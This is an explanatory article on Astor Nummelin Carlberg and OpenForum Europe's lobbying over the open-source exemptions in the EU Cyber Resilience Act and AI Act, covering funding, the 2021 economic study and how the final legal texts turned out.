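# Astor Nummelin Carlberg's advocacy for open source in the EU AI Act

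## Who Astor Nummelin Carlberg is and what OpenForum Europe does

Astor Nummelin Carlberg advocates for open-source software in EU policymaking. From January 2022 until early 2026 he led OpenForum Europe (OFE), a Brussels think tank on open standards and open source, and he now works for the software company SUSE. While he led OFE, the EU negotiated two laws that affect how people write and share code. The Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for products with digital elements, and the AI Act regulates artificial intelligence. OFE took roughly the same position on both laws, which was that people who publish code or AI models for anyone to use should not carry all the duties of a company that sells a finished product.

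This matters for AI because a developer who publishes a model can no longer recall it or monitor what users do with it. Supporters of lighter rules conclude that the duties belong with the companies that build products from the model, and add that a university group or a volunteer project could not pay for compliance. Supporters of stricter rules want more checks before release for the same reason. The scope of an open source exemption therefore determines which developers must test and document their models.

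Carlberg's personal contribution to the argument is hard to measure. The main texts on the AI Act are an April 2023 coalition letter that OFE signed and a post published under OFE's name. His own byline appears on a press release about the Cyber Resilience Act and on posts he wrote at SUSE in 2026. Positions on AI from before 2026 are therefore best read as OFE's or the coalition's. He was responsible for them as director, but he may not have drafted them.

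### Open source, open weights and EU lawmaking

A free and open-source licence lets anyone use, study, change and share a work for any purpose. This is fairly simple for ordinary software, because the source code is what a programmer needs to change the program. It is more complicated for AI models, whose behaviour comes mostly from their weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A developer can publish the weights but keep the training data and training code private, or attach a licence that forbids some uses. An open-weight model is one whose weights people can download, whatever its licence and whatever else stays private. Many open-weight models are not open source as programmers use the term, so a law that exempts "open-source AI" has to specify whether it means open-weight models or only those that are open source in the programmers' sense.

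The AI Act uses the term general-purpose AI (GPAI) model for a model that can perform many tasks and that developers can build into many products. The Act also sets an upper tier, GPAI models with systemic risk, and presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) belongs there.

A sentence's place in an EU law matters almost as much as its wording. The numbered articles create binding duties. The recitals, explanatory paragraphs before the articles, guide interpretation but create no obligation by themselves, so an advocate gains more from a favorable article than from a favorable recital. The European Commission drafts the law, the Parliament and the Council of member-state governments each work out their amendments, and the three then agree on a final text in closed negotiations called trilogues. Because these negotiations are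 closed, it is difficult to trace a sentence in the final law to any particular lobbyist.

### Career

Carlberg was an Accredited Parliamentary Assistant at the European Parliament before working at OpenForum Europe (OFE), according to OFE's 2022 speaker biography, *Astor Nummelin Carlberg*. He joined OFE in 2018 and was its policy director by February 2020, when he spoke at FOSDEM, a gathering of open-source developers in Brussels, according to FOSDEM's *Astor Nummelin Carlberg*. His 25-minute talk, "Engineers, Call Your Policy People!", covered lessons from the campaign against the EU's Copyright Directive.

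On 1 January 2022 he became executive director of OpenForum Europe, a non-profit think tank. He took over the tasks of the chief executive, Sachiko Muto, who had become chair in November 2021. The dates come from OpenForum Europe's *OFE announces upcoming leadership changes and sets stage for ambitious plans*. While leading the think tank, he also sat on the board of a trade association, APELL (the European Open Source Business Association). He was still on the board in November 2025, according to his biography for a research conference, OFA Symposium's *Astor Nummelin Carlberg*.

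OpenForum Europe (2026) announced on 30 January that Laszlo Igneczi would succeed Carlberg on 1 February, and that Carlberg would stay until the end of March to help with the handover. Igneczi had been director of the office that supports the EU's telecoms regulators for ten years. On 3 March, SUSE (2026) announced that it had appointed Carlberg "director, open source sovereignty and community engagement", a post in its digital sovereignty team. SUSE sells enterprise versions of open-source software, including infrastructure for running AI.

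### What OpenForum Europe does and who pays for it

OFE was founded in 2002 to speed up the adoption of open-source software by businesses, consumers and governments. It later focused more on open standards, the shared technical specifications that let one company's systems work with another's. Like other Brussels think tanks, it publishes research, holds events and comments on bills after the Commission proposes them. Its annual EU Open Source Policy Summit brings officials together with companies and developers. It recently responded to the proposals for a Public Procurement Act and a new regulation on standardisation. It also has a seat on the Commission's expert group on standards for information technology.

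The EU Transparency Register, in which lobbying organisations declare their activities, gives a rough measure of OFE's size and access. LobbyFacts' *OpenForum Europe AISBL*, a copy of the entry as of April 2024, shows 11 people involved in lobbying, or 9.75 full-time posts, and lists the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act among the files OFE followed in 2022. Carlberg held passes to the Parliament for several periods from April 2018 on. The last ran from 16 March 2023 to 16 March 2024 and covered most of the decisive negotiations over the AI Act, though a pass doesn't show whom he met. LobbyFacts counts six meetings between OFE and the top level of the Commission, all between December 2014 and February 2019 and none about AI, but its count excludes meetings with lower-level staff, who do much of the drafting.

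OpenForum Europe (OFE) gets its money from Commission grants and from supporters and partners. For 2021 it declared a budget of €370,573. Two Commission grants made up €66,100 of this, or about 18%, and the rest was listed as "other". OFE describes its backers on *Supporters and partners* as open-source foundations, small and medium-sized European companies, "global industry players" and representatives of the open community, and says on *Support OFE* that some organisations pay as long-term partners. In his *Letter from OpenForum Europe's New Executive Director* (2022), Carlberg thanked supporters and partners who, with the team, had "made all of our work and successes possible", and invited more companies to join.

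Several of the supporters are public:

- Linux Foundation Europe, the European arm of the organisation that hosts many of the largest open-source projects, became a supporter in October 2022, as Guadagnoli (2022) announced for OFE.
- Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and the Matrix.org Foundation, which looks after a standard for secure messaging, followed in February 2024. Nummelin Carlberg (2024), in *Mozilla and the Matrix.org Foundation join OFE as Supporters*, wrote that OFE wanted the "open" ethos represented in software regulation.
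- SUSE joined in January 2025. In the announcement by Pätsch (2025), *SUSE joins OFE as Supporter*, Carlberg welcomed the company that would hire him a year later.

OFE declares in the register that it does not represent commercial interests and that all its members are natural persons. Both statements can be true, but they leave out that organisations that produce, sell or host open-source software help pay for its work and stand to gain if the law spares open source. OFE's support also does not quite fit the usual picture of small European firms against American giants. Nextcloud, a German maker of file-sharing software and another supporter, praised OFE for pushing back against Big Tech lobbying, yet OFE carried out a study on a European fund for open-source maintenance with money from GitHub, which belongs to Microsoft.

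None of this shows that anyone bought OFE's positions. SUSE's support began after the EU had adopted both laws, so it cannot explain what OFE asked for during the negotiations, though it overlaps with the period when officials were working out how to apply them. By then, OFE had also been promoting open source for two decades. Its papers are best read as the work of an informed party with a stake in the outcome. Its account of how open-source projects function deserves a good deal of trust, but its estimates of what regulation would cost them, or of how small the risks are, need a second source.

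### The 2021 study of open source's economic impact

By the time negotiations on the two laws began, OFE had an economic study to draw on. The Commission had ordered it from OFE and the German research institute Fraunhofer ISI, and one of the two grants in OFE's register entry carries the study's contract number. The Commission published the study in September 2021 as *The impact of Open Source Software and Hardware on technological independence* (Blind, Böhm and colleagues, 2021). Three of the seven named authors, Muto, Sivan Pätsch and Paula Grzegorzewska, held posts at OFE, but Carlberg is not among the seven. The notes to a podcast interview, Sustain's *Astor Nummelin Carlberg of OFE on the Economic Impact of Open Source* (2022), call it a report he co-authored, but the title page is the more reliable source, so it is safer to say that he presented and promoted the study.

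The study combined case studies, a survey and a review of government policies with a statistical model, and the model produced the famous numbers. Blind and colleagues took data from GitHub, the largest site for hosting open-source code, and counted commits (saved changes to a program) and contributors (the people who make them) for each country. They then estimated how national output moved with those counts between 2000 and 2018. The starting point was a standard formula in economics, the Cobb-Douglas production function:

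Y = A · K^α · L^β

In this model, a country's output Y depends on its capital K, labour L and stock of knowledge A. The study adds measures of research and patents, and then open-source contributions. Because the variables enter as logarithms, each coefficient is an elasticity, the percentage by which GDP changes when that variable rises by 1%.

Treating the EU countries as one pool, they found that a 10% rise in commits goes with about 0.4% more GDP (an elasticity of 0.04), and a 10% rise in contributors with about 0.6% more (0.06). EU GDP in 2018 was about €15.9 trillion, so these increases come to roughly €63 billion and €95 billion, which is where the headline range of €65–95 billion comes from.

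The other headline number, €1 billion, is a separate estimate of the cost of the working time behind the more than 30 million commits that came from EU countries in 2018. The study's cost-benefit ratios are slightly above 1:10 on a cumulative basis and slightly above 1:4 once hardware and other capital costs are included. These are far lower than the return of 65 to 95 euros per euro that a hasty reader will infer from the abstract, which joins the two figures with "which resulted in".

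OpenForum Europe's own summary, *Open Source Impact Study*, is also confusing because it presents the same calculation as both an existing benefit and a future one. It says open source already contributes €65–95 billion to EU GDP, and a few lines later says a 10% rise in contributions would add 0.4% to 0.6% of GDP.

Some of the regression results rarely made the headlines. When Blind and colleagues separated a country's own commits from those of other EU countries, its own were associated with lower GDP (an elasticity of about −0.03) and the others' with higher GDP (about 0.065). Their explanation is that employers pay for the developers' time immediately, while every competitor gets the code for free. The pooled estimate of 0.04 relies on the assumption that domestic and foreign contributions have the same effect. The separate estimates contradict this, although they add up to about 0.035,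 close to the pooled figure. The model's negative coefficient for a country's own research and development spending is more worrying. Blind and colleagues call this "at first glance a puzzling result" and attribute it to the uncertain returns on research, but the coefficient could equally reflect something other than cause and effect.

GitHub records who contributes code but not who uses it, so the study had to assume that contribution and use are correlated. It could place only about half of the contributors in a particular country, so the €1 billion figure is probably too low.

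There is still a decent case that open-source code works as a common pool from which each country gains mainly through other people's labour. Lawmakers therefore have some reason to be careful about imposing costs on contributors. The model cannot estimate how large those costs would be under any given rule. The data cover software code and stop in 2018, so they provide no evidence about the benefits or risks of open-weight AI models.

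The study's policy recommendations may have mattered more for what followed than its economic figures did. Blind and colleagues warned that the liability disclaimers in open-source licences give developers "a false sense of security", since courts may not enforce them. They asked legislators to consider how far liability should reach individuals whose code ends up in someone else's product. They also wanted EU laws on open source to refer to the Open Source Definition, the list of licence criteria kept by the Open Source Initiative. On AI, they recommended public funding for open-source developers and clearer law on whether intellectual property covers trained models, and they complained that the Commission's AI policy papers did not mention the potential of open source. OFE's summary also named the AI Act as a place for open-source policy, whereas the study's executive summary had given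 the European Green Deal and the EU's industrial strategy as examples.

Carlberg discussed the study and his job in the Sustain interview of June 2022, before the campaigns on the two laws had properly begun. He called open source "a greenfield for policy makers", much as Muto had done when the study came out, and said that research on it was still "severely underfunded". He also said that "the classic Cathedral and Bazaar metaphor works with policy very well". The metaphor comes from the programmer Eric Raymond, who contrasted software that a small group builds behind closed doors with software that a crowd of volunteers improves in public. Applied to EU policy, it suggests that laws improve when more of the people they affect can inspect the drafts and report faults. That would fit his advice to engineers at FOSDEM two years earlier. It would also favour organisations like OFE, which can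 pass on developers' objections, since few volunteers have the time to follow a bill through the Parliament and the Council themselves.

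## The Cyber Resilience Act campaign, 2022–2024

OFE did a lot of this relaying on the Cyber Resilience Act, which the European Commission proposed on 15 September 2022. In the *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2022)454* (2022), the Commission put the worldwide cost of cybercrime at €5.5 trillion a year by 2021, and blamed widespread vulnerabilities, inconsistent security updates and buyers who cannot tell which products are secure. It proposed to bring software under the kind of product rules that already applied to goods such as toasters. A manufacturer would have to assess its product's risks, meet a list of security requirements, document all this and affix the CE marking, the label that declares compliance with EU rules. Makers of "critical" products, such as operating systems, would often need an outside auditor as well. Manufacturers who broke the rules could be fined.

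There was good reason for the Act to cover open source. According to berthub.eu's *EU CRA and the Open Source Ecosystem*, it makes up more than half the lines of code in most commercial products. A flaw in a popular component ends up in every product that contains it, and someone has to be responsible for that flaw. In a letter to the Parliament's industry committee, RIPE NCC, which manages internet addresses in Europe, said the Act could only reduce vulnerabilities in products if it also reduced them in open-source software. RIPE NCC also complained that the bill did not make clear which open-source developers it covered.

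### How a free project could have become a manufacturer

The bill's carve-out for open source was in recital 10 of the European Commission's *Proposal 15.9.2022, Cyber Resilience Act* (2022). It covered software "developed or supplied outside the course of a commercial activity". Commercial activity is the test in EU product law that decides whether supplying something brings a manufacturer's duties, and the bill did not define it. Aertsen, in *Open-source software vs. the proposed Cyber Resilience Act*, worked out what the test would mean for his employer, NLnet Labs, a non-profit that writes software for the internet's naming and routing systems. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

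1. A developer who publishes a program online supplies it in the EU, so everything depends on whether the supply is commercial.
2. The Commission's Blue Guide, a handbook on product rules, explains commercial activity as supplying goods "in a business related context". Officials judge this case by case, from the regularity of supply, the product and the supplier's intentions. Non-profits can qualify. The guide spares "occasional supplies by charities or hobbyists", but a project that has shipped releases for 40 years is hardly occasional.
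3. Recital 10 itself gave paid technical support as an example of commercial activity. A developer who gives a program away and charges for help with it would therefore probably be inside the law.
4. Such a developer is a manufacturer, with all of a manufacturer's paperwork. If the program is on the critical list, the developer may also have to pay an auditor.

The treatment of donations and employed contributors was less clear, because recital 10 mentioned neither. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, argued that a project would lose the exemption as soon as it accepted donations, however small. That was a pessimistic reading, but it was possible under a case-by-case test of intentions. The word "developed" caused a similar problem. Many maintainers work for companies that use their software, and an official could have decided that code written on company time was developed in the course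 of a commercial activity.

NLnet Labs is funded by donations and paid support and employs no lawyers or compliance staff. It expected almost all of its free software to count as critical. Aertsen estimated that about 2,000 installations ran one of its routing programs and 1,400 networks ran another, and that fewer than ten of these users paid for development. Because NLnet Labs did not charge for its software, it could not cover the cost of an audit by raising the price, as a software vendor could. Aertsen mostly accepted the security requirements, which he called "not unreasonable", but objected to the cost of proving compliance.

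### What OFE and the other campaigners asked for

OFE sent the Commission its feedback, *The CRA and Open Source Software* (OpenForum Europe, 2023), on 23 January 2023. Ciarán O'Riordan, its senior policy adviser, signed it, and Carlberg's name does not appear. The Eclipse Foundation and the Open Source Initiative supported it, as did three business associations: APELL, France's CNLL and Germany's OSB Alliance. OFE found three faults in recital 10:

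- The recital gave "innovation or research" as the reason for the exemption, which invited officials to apply it only to research. OFE wanted the purpose to be the development and distribution of open-source software.
- A recital was too weak for anyone to rely on. OFE wanted an article, with "shall" in place of "should".
- Developers could not tell whether they were "commercial". OFE preferred to avoid the word altogether, or at least to state that selling support does not make publication commercial.

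OFE also suggested four larger redesigns. One would have made compliance an optional seal of quality, which governments could then require when they buy software. This would have freed proprietary vendors from the duty too, giving up most of what the Commission wanted. The others were a full exemption for open source with voluntary certification, a shift of the duties away from manufacturers and distributors, and a gradual start with a few product categories. OFE warned that Europeans might otherwise lose access to security patches from foreign developers who ignored the Act. This could happen only if officials treated most freely published code as commercial, which the draft did not rule out.

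A coalition letter followed on 17 April 2023, separate from the AI Act letter that OFE signed the same month. Harris (2023) posted it on the Eclipse Foundation's site as *Open Letter to the European Commission on the Cyber Resilience Act*, although it was addressed to the Parliament and the Council. The letter lists 13 signatories, including OFE, Linux Foundation Europe and the Software Heritage Foundation. The Finnish centre COSS seems to be listed twice, and the Eclipse Foundation (2023) gave the number as twelve in its press release. Executive directors, board chairs and presidents signed for their organisations, but the letter does not name them, so either Carlberg or OFE's chair, Sachiko Muto, could have signed.

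The signatories claimed that open source makes up more than 70% of the software in European products with digital elements, and that the EU was about to regulate it "without an in-depth consultation". They put open source's economic impact in Europe at about 100 billion, giving no currency or source, though the figure is close to the top of the range in the 2021 study. They predicted a "chilling effect" on open-source development worldwide. They made four comparatively mild requests, asking legislators to recognise what is distinctive about open source, consult its developers during the negotiations, allow for different ways of developing software, and set up a permanent channel for dialogue.

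The complaint about consultation was well founded. The Open Source Initiative's *Why the European Commission must consult the Open Source communities* points out that the Commission's impact assessment lists no open-source communities among the stakeholders it consulted. The 70% figure is awkward for the campaign, though, because it indicates both how much a badly drafted Act would disrupt and how much code would escape any direct duty if legislators exempted open source.

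OFE was one of many groups campaigning. The Internet Society's *The EU’s Proposed Cyber Resilience Act Will Damage the Open Source Ecosystem* (2022) appeared in October 2022, three months before OFE's feedback. Like OFE, GitHub (2023) wanted the exemption in an article of the law, and it wanted the text to say that support, consulting and sponsorship are not products. Mike Milinkovich, the Eclipse Foundation's director, also thanked the Apache Software Foundation, Free Software Foundation Europe, Mozilla, the Python Software Foundation and others in *Good News on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2023). He credited OFE with a "pivotal role" in communication between these groups and singled out O'Riordan for coordinating their input. The Open Source Initiative recalled in *The European regulators listened to the Open Source communities!* that a group met regularly under OFE's coordination. Other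 participants therefore confirm that OFE coordinated the groups, but they do not trace any particular sentence of the law to OFE, and several groups had asked for much the same wording.

### Carlberg's press release of December 2023

The EU institutions announced a political agreement on 1 December 2023. Three days later, *EU Cyber Resilience Act Takes a Leap Forward* (Nummelin Carlberg, 2023) welcomed two clarifications. The release carries Nummelin Carlberg's byline on OFE's website, but it uses "we" and lists O'Riordan as the contact, so it is best read as OFE's position.

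One clarification was that supplying open-source software is not a commercial activity if the manufacturer does not monetise it. The other was that officials should ignore how a product was developed and who paid for the work. Together they meant that a company could now pay engineers to improve a free library without making the library commercial. Carlberg expected the wording to "give clarity to a lot of contributors, both commercial and non-commercial".

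He also warned that the Act "still presents a regulatory challenge for businesses involved in monetising software", a group that includes SUSE, his later employer. He argued that these businesses have to remain sustainable because Europe's IT systems depend on open source, and that development has to stay in Europe for the EU's security and digital sovereignty. He wanted clearer obligations and cooperative procedures, but did not ask for these businesses to be exempt. He expected attention to move to the technical standards that would spell out the Act's requirements.

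### What the final law contains

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* is dated 23 October 2024 and entered into force on 10 December. It applies only to products supplied in the course of a commercial activity. Recital 15 lists possible signs of such activity: a price for the product, support priced above its actual cost, an intention to monetise, a demand for personal data beyond what security or compatibility requires, and donations that exceed costs. Accepting donations without intending to make a profit does not count as commercial activity.

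Recital 18 contains both clarifications Carlberg welcomed. It also states that regular releases do not by themselves make a supply commercial, which addresses the worry about the Blue Guide. A non-profit's development work is not commercial if the organisation spends all its surplus on non-profit aims. The Act does not apply to people who contribute code to a project that is not under their responsibility.

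This was a large but incomplete success on OFE's three complaints. Recital 17 now gives the development and deployment of open-source software as a purpose. The word "commercial" remained, with a longer explanation, and its meaning for open source was still explained in the recitals. Carlberg's release quoted the agreed text as saying that unmonetised supply "is not considered" commercial, but the published recital says "should not be considered", the weaker verb that OFE had wanted to remove.

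The Act also created a category that Carlberg's release did not mention. An open-source software steward is an organisation, other than a manufacturer, that gives sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use and plays a main role in keeping it viable. Many stewards will be foundations, but a company can be one too. Article 24, *Obligations of open-source software stewards* (2024), requires a steward to:

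- adopt and document a cybersecurity policy that promotes secure development and the handling of vulnerabilities
- cooperate with the authorities on request and show them the policy if they give reasons
- report actively exploited vulnerabilities, to the extent that it takes part in the development
- report severe incidents that affect the systems it provides for that development.

Article 64, *Penalties* (2024), sets fines of up to €15 million or a share of turnover for manufacturers who breach their main duties. Legislators meant to spare stewards from fines, but the published text exempted them only from "paragraphs 3 to 9", leaving out paragraph 2, which sets the highest fines and covers breaches of the reporting duties. On a literal reading, a steward who failed to report could have faced the largest fine in the Act. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2025)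 changed the reference to "paragraphs 2 to 9" in July 2025, before any reporting duty applied.

The law takes effect in stages. According to the law firm DLA Piper, the rules for the bodies that assess products have applied since 11 June 2026, manufacturers have had to report since 11 September 2026, and most other duties begin on 11 December 2027. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, opened its reporting platform on 11 September 2026. Markovic (2026) reports in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* that the first version was only in English and had no interface for automatic submissions, so companies had to type each notification into a web form. ENISA upgraded the platform on 4 November, according to its page *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)*. Stewards do not have to report until December 2027.

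### One library under the rules

Suppose a hobbyist writes a library for decoding images, publishes it under a free and open-source licence and adds a donation link. A foundation hosts the code and manages its releases. A company builds the library into a doorbell camera that it sells in the EU.

A few paid support contracts could have made the hobbyist a manufacturer under the 2022 proposal, but under the final law the hobbyist has no duties as long as the library is not monetised. Commission guidance of July 2026 makes this position safer. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, a donation link does not show an intention to profit even if donations exceed costs, unless they work as a price for access. It also does not matter if users can buy support separately. The guidance is more generous than recital 15 but is not binding, so a court could still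 take a stricter view. A hobbyist who charged for the library itself would be a manufacturer.

The foundation is a steward if it plays a main role in keeping the library viable and the library is meant for commercial products. Regular funding or code from the camera company would be evidence of that commercial purpose. As a steward, the foundation has the duties in Article 24 but may not put a CE marking on the library.

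As the camera's manufacturer, the company must check that the library does not make the camera insecure, and must normally handle vulnerabilities for at least five years. The camera as a whole must comply, but the company is not responsible for the library's own compliance.

Suppose that in January 2028 the company learns, at nine on a Monday morning, that attackers are exploiting a flaw in the library to get into its cameras. According to ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), the company must send an early warning by nine on Tuesday and a fuller notification by nine on Thursday. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. If the foundation takes part in the development, it has the same deadlines from the time it finds out, but faces no fine for missing them. The hobbyist does not have to report anything or write a patch. If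 no patch comes, the company has to write one, pay someone else to, or replace the library.

### Who should answer for flaws

This division of duties follows the campaigners' main argument. The Open Source Initiative had recommended that only "a direct commercial beneficiary of deployment" should ever be responsible for the CE marking. The seller has revenue, chooses the components and knows what the product is for, while a volunteer has none of these advantages and can stop publishing. Bursell, who co-chairs a policy group at the Open Source Security Foundation, adds that maintainers have no legal or moral obligation to help manufacturers comply.

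This is a convincing answer to who is liable, but a weaker one to who will repair the code. While the bill was still in draft, Aertsen noticed that a manufacturer could satisfy its duty by isolating a risky component, which protects the product but leaves the library insecure. Milinkovich hoped that companies would pay for security work in the projects they depend on, since it makes little sense for hundreds of them to repeat the same work. The Act gives them a reason to do so but does not oblige them. In *Tracking CRA implementation for Free and Open Source Software and its Stewards*, Aertsen expected manufacturers who take part in a project to push it towards the Act's requirements anyway, so some of the burden may reach maintainers indirectly.

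Stewards may not fill the gap. Rybczynska (2025), in *Understanding Open Source Stewards and the Cyber Resilience Act*, objects that the Act assumes that stewards impose policies on projects, whereas many projects write their own and get only infrastructure and coordination from a foundation. Some projects will have no steward, and when someone downloads an unmonetised program directly from such a project, nobody has a legal duty to fix it.

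Small sellers who build on open source are manufacturers under the Act, but they lack a large company's compliance department. The Debian project, which maintains a free operating system, worried about these "digital artisans" and their modest products, and the Open Source Initiative agreed that they would need guidance from the Commission. Manufacturers' duty to check components begins in December 2027, so it is too early to know whether they will fund repairs to the libraries they use or just work around the flaws.

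## Negotiating the AI Act's open-source exemption, 2022–2024

The AI Act did not need an open-source exemption at first because the Commission's 2021 proposal regulated uses of AI. Software for screening job applicants, for example, would be high-risk whether its code was open or closed. The law would not cover a published model until a company built it into a high-risk system. *How will the AI Act deal with open source AI systems*, an analysis by the digital commons think tank Open Future, calls this approach "agnostic" about development methods.

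That changed in December 2022, when the member states in the Council extended the bill to systems that can perform many tasks. Their text covered such systems "including as open source software", a phrase that EleutherAI's *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act* later singled out. The Council exempted systems made only for research and those whose provider had excluded high-risk uses. Neither exception suited open source very well, because many groups publish models for general use, and a free and open-source licence permits use for any purpose, so a developer cannot easily exclude high-risk uses.

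Parliament then drafted an exemption. Its text of 23 March 2023 had four parts:

- The Act would not apply to free and open-source "AI components" (software, models and data) unless a provider supplied them as part of a system that was high-risk, prohibited or subject to transparency duties, as chatbots are.
- Publishing a component on an open repository would not count as placing it on the market.
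- Developers would not have to help companies that built high-risk systems from their components.
- General-purpose models would not get the exemption from the Act.

The draft recital also included the €65–95 billion estimate from the 2021 study that OFE helped write. This is the clearest trace of OFE's work in the negotiating texts, although the final recitals omit the figure.

### The letter of April 2023

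On 14 April 2023 OFE and seven other organisations wrote to four members of Parliament working on the bill, according to Open Future's *Open source community letter to the rapporteurs* (2023). The others were GitHub, Hugging Face (a company that hosts AI models), EleutherAI (a non-profit that trains open language models), LAION (a Hamburg non-profit that publishes datasets and models), Wikimedia, Creative Commons and Open Future. The letter's full text, Open Future's *AI Act open source exemption*, names organisations but no individuals.

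Carlberg's personal statements on the AI Act are scarce. In January 2024 he gave an interview on the Foundation for Public Code's podcast about public-sector software, *Let's talk about public code* (2024), but the episode description mentions the Cyber Resilience Act and the Product Liability Directive, not the AI Act. *Series of events by OFE* (2024) lists a webinar session that OFE held on the AI Act a month later. This shows that the organisation worked on the law, but not what its director thought of it.

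The signatories read Parliament's draft as keeping three groups of open-source AI under the law: everything deployed commercially; everything high-risk, banned or subject to transparency duties; and all general-purpose AI. They found "much of this scope" well-reasoned and wanted Parliament to delete only the sentence on general-purpose models. The commercial limit was weaker than they suggested, because the draft mentioned it only in a recital, not in the article.

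Their request was moderate towards companies but very generous to everyone else. On their reading, a company that sold an open model would still have had to comply. But a group that gave away an equally capable model would have had no duties under the Act, however dangerous the model, unless the group supplied it as part of a regulated system.

Article 28b of the draft would have required developers to register their models in an EU database. The letter's signatories wrote that EleutherAI had recently released "154 models for each of 16 general purpose AI model architectures", which would mean 2,464 registrations. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes the release, a set of language models for research, differently. It reports 16 models in eight sizes, with each size trained once on a large text collection and once on a copy without near-duplicates. The 154 are checkpoints,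 copies of one model's weights saved at different points. One dates from before training began, ten come from the first 512 steps, and the other 143 follow at intervals of 1,000 steps.

The draft did not settle what counted as a separate model, so the worry was legitimate, but the figure was a worst case that few regulators would have enforced. Sixteen registrations would have been more realistic, or fewer if officials had accepted one entry for the whole family, because nobody would build a product on a model that had completed 512 of its 143,000 training steps. Three months later, EleutherAI and its partners called such versions "intermediate checkpoints", though they added that these "are models in themselves".

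Pythia is better evidence for the letter's other main claim, that open models allow "widespread scrutiny" by academics, regulators and the public. Biderman and colleagues retrained some of the models with most pronouns made feminine in the data for the last 7% or 21% of training, and measured less gender bias on a targeted test. No outsider could repeat that with a closed model. EleutherAI and its partners cited a reporter who investigated why the photo app Lensa produced sexualised images of women. The reporter searched the public dataset behind the app's model and found pictures that encouraged this.

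Both investigations needed the training data as well as the weights, but neither the March draft nor the final Act makes open training data a condition of the exemption. The claim is therefore strong for projects as open as EleutherAI's and much weaker for open-weight models whose developers keep the data private.

### A narrower request from the same groups

Parliament kept the sentence. Its committees adopted their report on 11 May 2023, and on 14 June the full Parliament approved its position by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. "Foundation models", as Parliament now called them, stayed outside the exemption. The text also contradicted itself, since Article 28b imposed duties on foundation models under free and open-source licences, while recital 12b still said that publishing components on an open repository did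 not count as placing them on the market. Open Future's *Undermining the foundation of open source AI?* (2023) concluded that a developer could not tell which of the two applied.

In the same analysis, less than a month after signing the letter, Open Future supported including open models in the rules for foundation models. It wanted basic requirements for every such model and heavier ones for models that companies sell or deploy at scale. Six of the eight April signatories developed this into a joint paper in July, which OFE and Wikimedia did not sign. According to Open Future's *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act* (2023), the paper "explicitly does not propose a full-fledged exemption".

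All foundation models would have to meet requirements on transparency, data governance, documentation and risk assessment. The remaining duties would apply only to models on the commercial market or above some threshold. The six organisations gave practical reasons for the split:

- A quality management system needs staff who know the law, which a volunteer project cannot afford.
- Volunteers usually train on someone else's computers, so they cannot measure the energy use themselves.
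- A loose collaboration may have nobody to keep documents for ten years. EleutherAI was a volunteer group for nearly three years before it became a legal entity.

These are much better arguments than the 2,464 registrations because they identify duties that a competent and well-meaning developer could not fulfil. OFE did not sign, so they cannot be credited to it. That does not prove it disagreed, but its documented request remained the broader one from April.

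### The deal of December 2023

The exemption nearly disappeared in the trilogues. Mangin reports in *AI Act, co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models* that Spain, which held the Council presidency, proposed in November to abolish exemptions for open-source models. Spain also wanted stricter rules for "high-impact" models, while France and Germany objected to regulating models rather than the risks of particular systems.

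The Spanish proposal had a good case behind it. A model's licence has little bearing on what the model can do, so two equally capable models arguably need the same checks. The April letter partly answered this by arguing that paid and high-risk uses would stay under the law anyway, and that abolishing the exemption would mainly burden people who publish for research. That argument applies to EleutherAI, but not to a large company that gives a powerful model away to weaken its competitors.

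By 28 November the presidency had softened its position. It asked the member states whether they could accept an exemption for open models without systemic risk, in a note titled *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Council of the European Union, 2023). Under the draft attached to the note, models trained with more than 10^26 operations were presumed to have high-impact capabilities. By 7 December the negotiators had lowered this threshold to 10^25 and exempted most open models below it from part of the rules, according to Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023). They concluded the deal the next day.

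The result resembles what the April signatories wanted, but the documents do not show that the letter caused it. The signatories had distinguished between commercial and non-commercial supply, whereas the presidency used systemic risk as its criterion. French and German pressure for lighter rules on models is at least as plausible an explanation.

### What the final articles exempt

Most of the open-source exemption is in three provisions of the Act. Article 2(12), as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, excludes AI systems released under free and open-source licences unless they are high-risk, fall under the prohibitions in Article 5 or have transparency duties under Article 50. The Act imposes few duties on other systems anyway, so this exclusion exempts less than it seems to. Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) calls it "surprisingly limited".

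Under Article 25(4), a company that builds a high-risk system and its suppliers must agree in writing on the information and help the company needs to comply. People who publish open-source tools and components are exempt, but publishers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models are not, according to the European Commission's *Article 25* page. The EU amended this paragraph in 2026 and kept the distinction. The Act encourages developers of the exempt components to publish model cards, short documents that describe a model and its limits. The European Commission's *Recital 89* page shows that the Act keeps this advice from the March draft but no longer includes GPAI models in it.

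Article 53(2) is the exemption for GPAI models themselves. The European Commission's *Article 53* page lists four duties for every provider: technical documentation for the authorities, documentation for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy, and a public summary of the training content. Providers of open models are exempt from the two documentation duties if the licence allows access, use, modification and distribution, and the model's weights, architecture and usage information are public. Under Recital 102, the licence may also require users to credit the developer and share their versions on similar terms.

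The European Commission's *Recital 104* page explains that the copyright policy and the training summary are still required because publishing weights does not reveal what the developer trained on. Models with systemic risk lose the exemption entirely, since legislators did not consider an open licence a sufficient reason to excuse them. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* notes that, under Article 54(6), open-source developers outside the EU also need not appoint a representative in the EU for models below the systemic-risk tier.

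The test for losing the exemption changed little from the March draft, which had followed the "commercial activity" wording of the Cyber Resilience Act proposal. Under the European Commission's *Recital 103*, a provider loses the exemption by charging a price or by making money from support, a platform or the use of personal data for purposes beyond security, compatibility or interoperability. Deals between microenterprises, firms with fewer than ten employees, do not count. The campaigners did better on the Cyber Resilience Act. Unlike the AI Act, its final text treats paid support as a sign of commercial activity only if the price exceeds the actual cost.

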